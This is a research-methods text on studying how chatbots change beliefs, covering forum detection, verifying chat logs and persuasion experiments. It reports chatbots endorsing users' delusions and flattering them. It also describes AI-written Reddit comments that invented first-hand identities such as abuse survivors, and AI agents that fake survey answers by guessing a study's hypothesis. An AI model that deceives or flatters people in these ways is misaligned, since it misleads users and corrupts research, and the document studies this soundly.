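Ibrahim and Zaki also tested the post counts by repeating the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Any apparent effect at these placebo dates must have a cause other than ChatGPT. In six forums for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, posts fell by 18.3% relative to hobby forums after ChatGPT's release, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). But the same forums had been losing about 18% a year at the placebo dates. Without the placebo test, a researcher could easily have blamed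 ChatGPT for a decline that began years earlier. They did not run the detector at the placebo dates, so average detector scores in the two kinds of forum may also have been diverging before ChatGPT's release.

The method worked much less well on comments. Fast-DetectGPT distinguished GPT-4o's replies from human comments fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its AUROC for the other three models was only 0.55 to 0.66. Converting scores into shares gives absurd results when the separation is this weak. GLM-5.2's replies scored only 0.20 units above human comments, so the observed difference of −0.065 would mean the machine-written share had fallen by about 33 percentage points in advice forums relative to hobby forums.

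Ibrahim and Zaki therefore added a second detector, Binoculars, which uses two language models instead of one. It could also recognise replies by Claude Sonnet 4 (AUROC 0.85), and with it they found no significant difference between the two kinds of forum. Neither detector was reliable enough on DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2 to support an estimate, so comments written by those models could have increased without being detected. The counts by La Cava and colleagues also come from Fast-DetectGPT scores of comments, which is another reason to think they are too low.

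This design has two limits that matter for a study of beliefs. It measures only differences, so if machine text had grown by 20 points in both kinds of forum, the estimate would be zero. It also can't cancel out a change in how people write. If a forum's members pick up a chatbot's style over the years, their average score will rise, and it would be a mistake to convert that rise into a share of machine-written posts.

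### Invented lives on r/changemyview

Even a small share of machine text can do serious damage if it contains invented experiences. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models drafted 16 replies to each chosen post, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account published the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. For some posts, a model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that the reply could be tailored to that person.

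Many of the replies included a made-up life story. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the characters. In one comment, the invented narrator said that when he was 15, a 22-year-old woman had targeted him and several other children, and that reporting laws were different then. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that 42.9% of the 1,532 comments that became public claimed a personal identity and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience.

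A researcher studying how male survivors talk about consent could have downloaded that comment and quoted it as testimony. Its hesitations and period detail are what she would expect from a real account. Reading it closely would not have helped her much in recognizing it as false. The Zurich team read every comment before posting it, to make sure it was harmless, and still posted this false account.

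According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is limited evidence that the comments fooled everyone, because some users may have kept their suspicions to themselves. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they assured members that one of the forum's rules didn't stop them from discussing the fake accounts, which suggests that members usually avoid such accusations. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts for violating its terms of service, though the moderators don't say which terms.

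The experiment also measured belief change by counting "deltas", which people on r/changemyview award to comments that have changed their view. The AI comments earned a delta between 9% and 18% of the time, depending on how the team had produced them, compared with 3% for human comments. This large gap does not come from a randomized comparison, because the team randomly assigned posts only to different kinds of AI reply. The team also dropped 583 of its 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. A delta is a public statement made soon after reading an argument, and the abstract reports no follow-up to see whether the new view lasted. Some people may also have awarded deltas in response to personal experiences that the AI had made up.

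Other researchers should not copy the experiment. The forum bans undisclosed AI text, and its members had not agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a formal warning. It also quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, they may write less openly, which would harm later studies of the forum. Researchers can still use the public comments to test detectors, because they are a rare collection of forum text known to be machine-written.

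### A procedure for forum studies

A researcher planning a forum study should start by contacting the forum's moderators. The moderators of r/changemyview say they are happy to help researchers who contact them beforehand. Moderators can explain which rules applied when people wrote the posts and how strictly they enforced them. A ban on discussing sentience, for example, would leave a gap in the data that isn't visible from the posts alone.

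She should then sample accounts instead of posts. Suppose 90 members post once each, and nine of them say that their chatbot is conscious. Ten other members each post 30 AI-written manifestos making the same claim. The claim then appears in 309 of the 390 posts (79%) but comes from only 19 of the 100 accounts. She should draw the accounts from the full list of posts, since a list of top-ranked posts over-represents popular writers, and she should include people who posted only once or twice. Coppolillo and Ferrara kept only members with more than five posts or comments, which suited a study of highly engaged users but would misrepresent the forum as a whole. Counting accounts can still overcount people, since one person or team can run several accounts. The Zurich team ran more than 30.

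For each account, the researcher needs a baseline of posts from before 2022, which show how the person wrote without a chatbot and occasionally what they thought about AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so this cutoff leaves a margin for people who tried earlier tools. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is too new to have posts that old, so the baseline has to come from what its members wrote elsewhere on Reddit. The histories that Coppolillo and Ferrara collected begin in January 2023, slightly too late to provide this baseline. Many accounts won't have any posts from before 2022. The researcher should report on those accounts separately rather than drop them, because some people may have joined Reddit only after becoming attached to a chatbot.

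Following accounts in this way reduces users' privacy. Ibrahim and Zaki didn't collect usernames because their sample included forums for grieving people and survivors of abuse, and a posting history can identify someone. A researcher who needs the histories should replace usernames with codes, delete the text after scoring and coding it, and avoid quoting posts that a search engine could find.

Coders should then separate the human's words from the chatbot's, marking which part of each post the person seems to have written, which part the post presents as the chatbot's, and which parts they can't assign. They should judge the person's beliefs from the human part alone, preferably without seeing the rest. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." That statement is clear, and a manifesto pasted underneath it shouldn't change its classification. The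 member who let Rodrick introduce himself said nothing about whether Rodrick was conscious, so the right code is "no statement". A few preambles may also be machine-written, and most are too short for a detector to check.

A researcher can run a detector on longer passages that nobody has marked as AI text. She should compare average scores between groups and periods, as Ibrahim and Zaki did, and match the passages by length. She should calculate in advance how large a machine-written share would overturn her result. To convert scores into shares, she needs samples that current models have written in the forum's style. If the detector can't distinguish these samples from the old human posts, she can't estimate a share and should say so. She should also run the whole comparison on two periods before 2022, such as 2018 and 2020, because ChatGPT can't have caused any difference between them.

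None of this shows what the owner of an account full of manifestos believes. To find out, the researcher has to interview a random sample of these owners, including those who have stopped posting about AI. She should get the moderators' consent before approaching them, since the moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI have complained about "unapproved, behind-the-scenes outreach". A spoken interview is better than a written one, because a chatbot could answer written questions. The interviewer should first ask what the person thinks about the subject now, then show them an old post and ask who wrote it, what they had asked the chatbot for, and which sentences they would still defend.

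Some people will decline to be interviewed, and the researcher should report how many, because those who let a chatbot write everything may be the least willing to talk. Others may misremember what they used to think, so a post from 2021 is better evidence of a person's former views than an interview today. If the person has kept the log of their conversation with the chatbot, the researcher may be able to tell from it whether they asked for a manifesto or the chatbot offered to write one.

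## Verifying testimonials and conversation logs

A conversation log, the stored record of what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other, can back up a person's story about what a chatbot did to them, while the wording of the story is much weaker evidence. Suppose a woman lost her job after months of believing that a chatbot had chosen her for a mission. She finds it painful to write about, so she gives a chatbot her notes and submits the clear account it produces. A man who has only ever asked a chatbot for recipes invents a similar story and types it himself. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag her true story and pass his invented one. The same can happen with stories of benefit, such as a chatbot curing someone's loneliness.

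Researchers need evidence of a text's provenance, meaning where it came from and who handled it. For a testimonial, they need to know whether the person exists, whether the conversations took place and whether the later events it describes happened.

### Grading a testimonial

One way to grade testimonials is by how hard a false one would be to produce.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it adds | What can still be wrong |
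|---|---|---|
| Anonymous post or web form | Someone submitted the story | The person, the conversations and the events may all be invented |
| Account from a named person | A real person stands behind the story | The person may exaggerate, misremember or have a chatbot write it |
| Live interview | The person answers unexpected questions in their own words | The researcher has only their word for what the chatbot wrote |
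| Exported log | The wording of the conversations, and often their dates | The person may have edited, staged or left out conversations |
| Log with outside corroboration | Relatives, reporters, or medical or court records confirm the events | The chatbot may not have caused them |

The grades measure how well a story is verified, not how much it reveals about belief. For example, an interview can reveal more than a log about what someone believes today.

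Large collections tend to be at the bottom of the table. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports submitted through the website of the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. Removing duplicates and reports with too little detail left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the 185 described delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious (47 of the 102). The support group had removed names and contact details to protect privacy, so the researchers could not ask anyone for a log or a medical record. They call their findings a preliminary signal and don't use them to estimate how common such harm is or what causes it.

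The findings also vary with who makes the report. Loss of insight, the inability to recognise one's beliefs as false, was 37.9 percentage points more common in second-hand reports than in first-hand ones. People who still lack insight can hardly report it, but relatives may also be more likely to write in about severe cases. A previous psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 54.7% of first-hand reports and 8.9% of second-hand ones, but the form for relatives had no question about diagnoses. Pooling the two kinds of report would produce figures that depended partly on how many relatives had written in.

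Medical and court records can raise a case to the top grade, but only for the facts they establish independently. Olsen and colleagues reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. A psychiatrist can confirm that a patient was ill, but may have only the patient's word for what the chatbot wrote. The seven lawsuits that two legal organisations filed against OpenAI in November 2025 contain one side's allegations. They become stronger evidence if the court obtains records that the other side has had a chance to dispute.

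### Nineteen users' logs

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants responded to an online survey that the team ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had investigated.

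The team excluded eight logs in languages other than English, logs with no sign of delusions, and files that were hard to process, such as images. All 19 users wrote at some point as though the chatbot were sentient. This result is partly due to the selection, because the team counted such messages as a sign of delusion when choosing the logs.

Some of these cases reach the top grade. The journalists confirmed real-life events that the logs described. The team also interviewed many of the participants, whose accounts matched their logs. The journalists' checks are stronger evidence than the interviews, because someone who faked a log could also tell a matching story.

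Some of the files would be easier to fake than others. Ten participants supplied data files in ChatGPT's official export format, which includes dates. These files hold about 90% of the messages, and the largest contains 121,415 messages written over 583 days, far more than anyone would plausibly fake for a study. Eight participants supplied Word or PDF files. Five of those files hold a single conversation each, the shortest with 125 messages, which someone could invent in an afternoon.

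The researchers couldn't read every message closely, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label them. Given each message and the three before it, the model scored how well the message matched each of 28 codes, such as "the user endorses a delusion". To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages per code, ten that the model had flagged and ten at random, or 560 in total. Three people judged each message, and the model's labels matched the majority judgment 77.9% of the time.

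Some of that agreement is luck. Given how often the model and the majority each said yes, they would have agreed on about 49% of the messages by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement:

κ = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The published value for agreement between the model and the human raters is 0.566. The raters agreed with one another only slightly more (0.613 on a similar measure), so the judgments are hard for people too. The overall figure also understates how often the model wrongly flagged ordinary messages. It flagged 49 of the 280 random messages, and the human majority agreed with only 19 of those flags.

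### What the logs show about belief

On average, the model flagged 15.5% of a participant's messages as endorsing a delusion. This figure is uncertain because the researchers checked that code on only 20 messages. The model had flagged 12 of them, and the human majority agreed with 8. The majority also found delusions in 2 of the 8 that the model had not flagged. If the same proportions held for every message, the true share would be about 31% (two thirds of the 15.5%, plus a quarter of the remaining 84.5%). With so few messages checked, it could also be 10% or 50%.

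The logs are still good evidence that these people repeatedly stated extraordinary beliefs at the time. One wrote, "this is a conversation between two sentient beings". Others said they could travel faster than light or see into the future. But a statement in a chat may be role-play. The team revised its instructions many times to help the model recognise role-play, but one participant started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. In such a case, there may be no single message that marks the change from fiction to belief.

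A log also separates the user's words from the chatbot's, which most forum posts don't. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29.4% of their messages on average, nearly twice the users' rate. A researcher who counted every message as evidence of the user's beliefs would therefore greatly overstate how often the user expressed a delusion.

The 19 logs cannot show how common such delusions are, because nobody knows how many users these people represent. They also leave out people who never came forward. Someone who still believes that a chatbot is divine has no reason to join a support group for people deluded by chatbots, and someone who recovered within a week may not bother. On its website, SPIRALS, the Stanford team asks visitors whether they have had a harmful experience with a chatbot, so people with good experiences have no reason to respond either.

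The logs also can't establish whether the chatbot caused the delusions. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 people to estimate who influenced whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with every turn. A version in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots had no effect on users. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but this effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but took almost twice as long to halve.

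This is better evidence of influence than a simple correlation because it accounts for what each side had written before. But one message can help predict another without causing it. If a user is becoming manic for some other reason, both sides of the conversation may get stranger as the illness develops. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that the decisive experiment, varying how chatbots respond to people at risk of delusions, would be unethical.

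### What live questioning adds

Interviews can fill some of these gaps. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. The interviews began in November 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the team had 15 participants by April 2026, according to its poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026). The team recruited participants from an online community for people with this experience, so the interviews have the same selection problem as the logs.

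Participants could explain their motives and what happened away from the screen. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or grand theories. Some had contacted outsiders about their discoveries or pursued patents, and some had lost sleep or money. Participants could also say how they now saw the episode. One said, "I was just wrong", which is direct evidence of a changed belief. A log that ended mid-episode would not contain that evidence.

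Interviewers can also ask whether a chatbot helped shape the testimonial. One participant said, "I tried to get it to help me analyze the spiral." Someone who works out what happened with a chatbot's help may later give its explanation as their own, even in a spoken interview with no AI present. People may also misremember what they believed at the time. An interviewer should therefore ask for the story first, then ask whether the person has discussed it with a chatbot, and only then open the log with them. If the interview and the log differ, the log is usually better evidence of what the person wrote, while the interview is usually better evidence of what they meant.

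### How a log can mislead

Anyone can edit a Word document or an exported data file. Screenshots are no more reliable, because a web browser lets its user change the words on a page before taking the picture. They also leave out the messages before and after. A person can stage a conversation without editing anything, by telling the chatbot to play a conscious being and then submitting only the later messages. Dates make staging harder to hide, because a conversation that supposedly lasted months should have timestamps spread over months.

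Even an authentic log may not show how the conversation unfolded. ChatGPT stores each conversation as a tree, which gains a branch whenever the user regenerates a reply or edits an earlier message. Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch to analyse, generally the one the user had last been on. Suppose a user asks whether the chatbot is conscious and, after four denials, regenerates the reply again and gets a yes. The chosen branch would show only the question and the yes. A researcher who has the full export should count the abandoned branches, which may reveal what the user wanted to hear.

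The user's side of a conversation log may also contain machine-written text. One of the 19 participants asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into many new conversations. In the log, those words appear under the user's name. A researcher can detect such copying by searching the chatbot's earlier messages for any long passage that the user sent. The search will miss text from a different chatbot, and it works poorly on a partial log. Some accounts on public forums also post a chatbot persona's words as their own messages.

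Running a conversation again is not a reliable test of whether its log is genuine, because a model may not reproduce replies it really gave. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had current models write the next reply to 589 conversation histories from 18 participants. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but its new ones were delusional or flattering far less often than the originals. One reason is that the team had picked conversations that went badly, and a new attempt will often go better. The replays may also have lacked hidden instructions and memories from the user's other conversations.

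Many people won't share their logs. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reuses data from a survey of 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, two companion chatbots. Of these, 167 agreed to donate conversations, but 37 supplied only screenshots of fragments, leaving 130 people with usable transcripts. Asking for only one message doesn't necessarily help. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) asked 1,343 chatbot users to share the latest message they had sent for emotional support, and 54.4% shared something, ranging from 38.5% in Germany to 67.4% in the UK. A comparison of the two countries' messages would therefore partly reflect their attitudes to privacy. Of the 731 shared texts, 213 fell into a leftover group that included filler and refusals.

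### Studies of companies' own records

Chatbot companies don't depend on donations, and users can't alter the copies of conversations stored on a company's servers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually emotionally attached to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

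OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system flags all of them along with 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, and five in seven of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the system's actual false positive rate. OpenAI also warns that later figures may not be comparable because it keeps changing its methods. A perfect count would still include people who would have been ill even without ChatGPT.

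Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them. In 0.048%, or roughly 720 conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. They consider this a lower bound, since people who act on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

These percentages are not comparable with the 15.5% from the donated logs, which is a share of messages from people chosen because something had gone wrong. The Claude study has a far better sample but much less information about each person. Privacy rules limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, while one participant in the Stanford study had 984 conversations. A belief that grew over months could look mild in each conversation. The check on the AI's labels was also lenient. More than 95%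 of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that standard "severe" would count as agreement when the human chose "moderate".

Outsiders usually cannot repeat such studies. An opinion piece published by UC Riverside (2025) accuses OpenAI of withholding the usage records that would most help researchers, while offering them grants of $5,000 to $100,000 for work on AI and mental health. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

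In 2026 Anthropic tried a limited form of access, in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received only categories and percentages. They could publish results that embarrassed Anthropic, but the company could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude.

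Under this arrangement, nobody could check Claude's answers against the conversations. The teams tested their questions on a public dataset first, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. The three studies covered collaboration, users' feelings and time saved, so none measured whether Claude had changed anyone's beliefs. A team measuring that would also need to follow the same people over time and ask them what they thought, and neither is possible with aggregated percentages.

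### Watermarks and signed credentials

Two technologies could supply some provenance automatically. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a chatbot's choice of words. In one well-known design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the possible next words into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can repeat the division and count the green words. About half the words in ordinary text should be green. If a text has T words and G of them are green, the test is:

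z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

The watermark score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green words, the ones the watermark favors, exceeds what chance would give. A 200-word text with 150 green words scores 7.1, which chance would almost never produce. A 12-word survey answer with the same proportion, 9 green words, scores only 1.7, and about 7% of unwatermarked answers of that length would have at least 9 green words.

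A clear watermark would be strong evidence that a particular company's model produced most of the words. It wouldn't show whether the story was true. The woman who lost her job would still be telling the truth if her account had a watermark. Watermarks could be more useful for checking conversation logs. A watermark in the chatbot's half would make it less likely that the user had invented the replies, and one in the user's half would reveal pasted machine text.

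This kind of watermark survives copying and pasting because it is in the words themselves, but text entered in a survey form often has no watermark. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, but researchers can't assume that every other chatbot's text is watermarked. People who run freely available models on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Rewording or translating the text also weakens the pattern, and outsiders can't look for it without the key or the company's checking tool. The absence of a watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text.

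To make a signed content credential, the software that creates a file computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and attaches a statement of what made the file and when. It then signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and changing a single character of the file makes the check fail. A valid credential proves that the file is unchanged since the signer approved it, but not that the contents are true, and it is only as trustworthy as the signer.

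Credentials suit photographs, videos and documents, which people usually pass on as whole files. When someone pastes a paragraph from a signed document into a survey form, the form receives the words without the credential. Developers can hide a credential in the text as invisible characters, but many programs remove them, and retyping the text always does.

Signatures would be much more useful on exported logs, which are files. If a chatbot company signed each export, with the dates and every branch included, a researcher could be confident that the participant had not altered it. The participant could still have staged the conversation or pasted in another chatbot's text, so the researcher would still need to interview them. Without signed exports, a researcher can ask the participant to share their screen on a video call, open their chatbot account and go to a few dates the researcher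 picks on the spot. If the conversations on the screen match the file, the participant probably didn't edit it.

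## Running experiments on belief change

Even with a verified log, researchers can't tell what a user would have believed without the chatbot. To find out, they randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot and others to do something else, then compare the groups' beliefs. These experiments have found changes in conspiracy beliefs and political opinions, and most of the changes are too large for machine-written answers to be a likely explanation. Such answers are a bigger threat to studies of small effects and to studies that give people a chatbot for weeks.

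### What random assignment fixes

Random assignment puts roughly equal shares of every kind of person in each group, including people who would paste in chatbot answers whichever group they were in. Their answers therefore shrink the measured effect but don't reverse it.

Random assignment can't make a pasted answer reveal what the participant believes, though. It also balances only the habits that people bring to the study, and a month with a chatbot may give them new ones. Suppose that people in both groups put the probability that chatbots are conscious at 30% on average, and that the month changes nobody's mind. At the end, 20% of the chatbot group and 5% of the control group have a chatbot answer for them, and it always gives 5%. The chatbot group then averages 25% and the control group 28.75%, so the study wrongly finds that using a chatbot lowers belief by 3.75 points. When the treatment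 has no real effect, the false one is:

false effect = (p₁ − p₀) × (m − b)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of machine answers in the chatbot and control groups, m is the machine's average answer and b is people's average belief. In the example, the false effect is (0.20 − 0.05) × (5 − 30) = −3.75. It disappears if the two shares are equal or if m equals b. A researcher can estimate m in advance by asking the most popular chatbots her questions many times, which at least tells her which direction contamination would push the result.

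### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiments are by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They recruited Americans through CloudResearch's Connect panel and asked them to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, 60% of participants then had a three-round conversation with the model, which tried to persuade them that the theory was false. The rest talked to it about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Everyone rated the sentence again after the conversation.

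According to the original paper, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment (d = 1.15). In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points (d = 0.79). When the team contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, it found no significant change in their belief since the end of the conversation.

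The control group is a strength of the design. Everyone had a similar conversation with the same chatbot, so the treatment was unlikely to make one group much more willing than the other to use AI for the final answers. The researchers also screened people before assigning them to groups. A writing test, meant partly to keep out automated programs, removed 70 of the 1,190 people who began the first experiment, and attention checks removed 13 more. In the second experiment, they also disabled copying and pasting.

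Contamination could still have biased the result in either direction. A participant who had another chatbot write his side of the conversation, and read none of it, would probably give the same rating before and after, which would make the effect look smaller. The effect was smaller, at 11.0 points (d = 0.53), in a supplementary sample from Lucid, whose respondents are relatively inattentive. That is consistent with this kind of contamination, though the two samples may have differed in other ways.

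An AI agent might do the opposite by guessing the hypothesis, as Westwood's usually could, and reporting that it had been persuaded. But for agents to produce the whole 12.3-point effect, they would have to make up about a quarter of the treatment group and each lower their rating by 50 points, while any in the control group didn't change theirs. This is very unlikely, because the first experiment took place in January 2024, well before the agents that Westwood and Rilla's team tested.

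In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about the paper, as Phelan describes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers' analysis code had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described, and an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating those results when it issued the notice.

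The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, lists 2,044 believers with ratings from before and after the conversation, while the original paper reported 2,190. It also includes a table that traces each response through the screening. Researchers should publish such a table from the start with every study of this kind. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

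Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 people from Connect to find out why the conversations work, removing possible causes one at a time. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced it with a single tailored message. It fell substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments. People who paste messages back and forth without reading them wouldn't respond to that difference, so many participants were evidently reading. But the comparison doesn't rule out AI agents, which would also read the messages.

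These experiments began with a CAPTCHA, and a language model scored a writing test and was told to flag answers that were incoherent, low-effort or apparently AI-written. The CAPTCHA removed only 8 of the 3,988 people who entered the first experiment. The article's list of exclusions doesn't count the writing test separately, so it doesn't show how many answers the model judged to be AI-written. After the first experiment, participants explained in a sentence or two why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them, and the researchers used these explanations to support their conclusion about facts. A participant could easily have a chatbot write such an explanation, so this written evidence is less protected from AI use than the ratings are.

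### Changing political opinions

The largest experiments are by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 76,977 British adults from Prolific talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the model moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

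Participants had to pass a writing test before treatment. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a condition, and there was some evidence that dropout differed between conditions. The researchers therefore repeated their analyses using people's initial ratings in place of missing final ones, and the main results held. The outcome was a rating, so pasted text couldn't change it directly. But someone who used another chatbot to write their messages would have missed the treatment, which would make the effect look smaller.

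Experiments on voters found smaller effects on better-known topics. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, people who talked to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who talked to one supporting Donald Trump. In Canada, the corresponding figure for Mark Carney was 8.4 points. The US experiment had over 2,000 participants. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, it found shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

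Agents could produce small effects like these much more easily than large ones. Suppose each agent moves its rating 50 points in the direction the chatbot argues for, while the ratings of agents in the control group don't change. Agents would have to make up 19% of the treatment group to produce an effect of 9.4 points, but only 5% to produce one of 2.5 points. They wouldn't need to guess the purpose of the study, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

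Few agents could have completed such a survey in 2024, so this probably doesn't explain the original US result. Anyone repeating the experiment now would have to take seriously the possibility that 5% of respondents are agents, at least on the worse platforms. The study's supplement includes an analysis that excludes low-quality data, and a repetition should also report what share of each group its checks flagged.

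### Weeks of chatbot use

The persuasion experiments last minutes and use chatbots instructed to argue, whereas most people use chatbots for months, and nobody has told the chatbot to change their minds. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use. For three weeks, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. Compared with the word games, the chatbot had no significant effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. Chatbot users did report a stronger desire to connect socially, averaging 1.95 on day 7 and 1.94 on day 14, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 for the word-game group.

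Participants kept to the task on 6.60 days a week in the chatbot group and 6.62 in the word-game group, so it is unlikely that one group tried harder. These figures don't measure how much the word-game players used ChatGPT in their own time. If many of them used it, the study would underestimate the effect of using a chatbot.

AI-assisted answers could also create or hide an effect. One group used a chatbot nearly every day and the other played a word game, so the chatbot group may have been more likely to ask a chatbot for help with the questionnaire. If they did, and the chatbot gave moderate answers about loneliness, those answers could have hidden a real effect. Nothing suggests that this happened, but screening both groups the same way at the start wouldn't have prevented it.

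*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) avoids part of the problem by comparing different ways of using a chatbot. The researchers varied whether participants typed or spoke and assigned them one of three types of conversation, then measured four psychosocial outcomes. When everyone uses a chatbot, the groups are less likely to differ in how many people use one to answer the study's questions. But the comparison can show only whether one kind of use differs in effect from another.

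### Why dropping flagged people can bias the result

Deleting machine-written answers at the end of an experiment can make the two groups unequal, even if the researcher has a perfect detector and applies the same rule to both.

Suppose each group has 400 sceptics, who put the probability that chatbots are conscious at 20%, and 100 enthusiasts, who put it at 60%. Each group averages 28%, and the treatment changes nobody's belief. At the end, 60 enthusiasts in the chatbot group and 10 in the control group have a chatbot answer for them. If the researcher deletes these people, 40 enthusiasts remain in the chatbot group and 90 in the control group. The averages become 23.6% and 27.3%, so the treatment falsely appears to lower belief by 3.7 points. If she keeps the machine answers and each is 5%, the averages are 21.4% and 26.9%, and the error grows to 5.5 points.

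She could instead replace each machine answer with the same person's rating from before the treatment. That gives the right result in this example, with both groups averaging 28%. But it assumes the treatment had no effect on the people she flagged. If chatbots had changed the minds of the people who came to rely on them most, she would underestimate the effect.

Participants who quit partway through cause the same problem. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans through CloudResearch just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Half of the participants talked to a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about the event, a quarter debated cats and dogs with it, and a quarter read a list of facts. Among people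 who held such a theory, the arguments lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than the debate about pets did.

In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after the conversation about the conspiracy, compared with 3 in the pet group and none in the fact group, although the conspiracy group was only about twice as large as each of the others. Those who quit trusted AI slightly more than those who stayed. The team kept them in the analysis and assumed that their beliefs hadn't changed. The main results also held when the team assumed the worst about who had quit, although the margins of error for some comparisons in the Trump experiment then included zero.

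The same team kept 34 conversations in its main analysis even though the chatbot had wrongly insisted in them that Kirk was still alive, because the error could occur only after people had been assigned to groups. Who returns for a follow-up can also affect the results. About a month later, people who had heard the arguments scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories. After the team gave more weight to the kinds of people who had been less likely to return, the difference was 2.3 points and no longer statistically significant.

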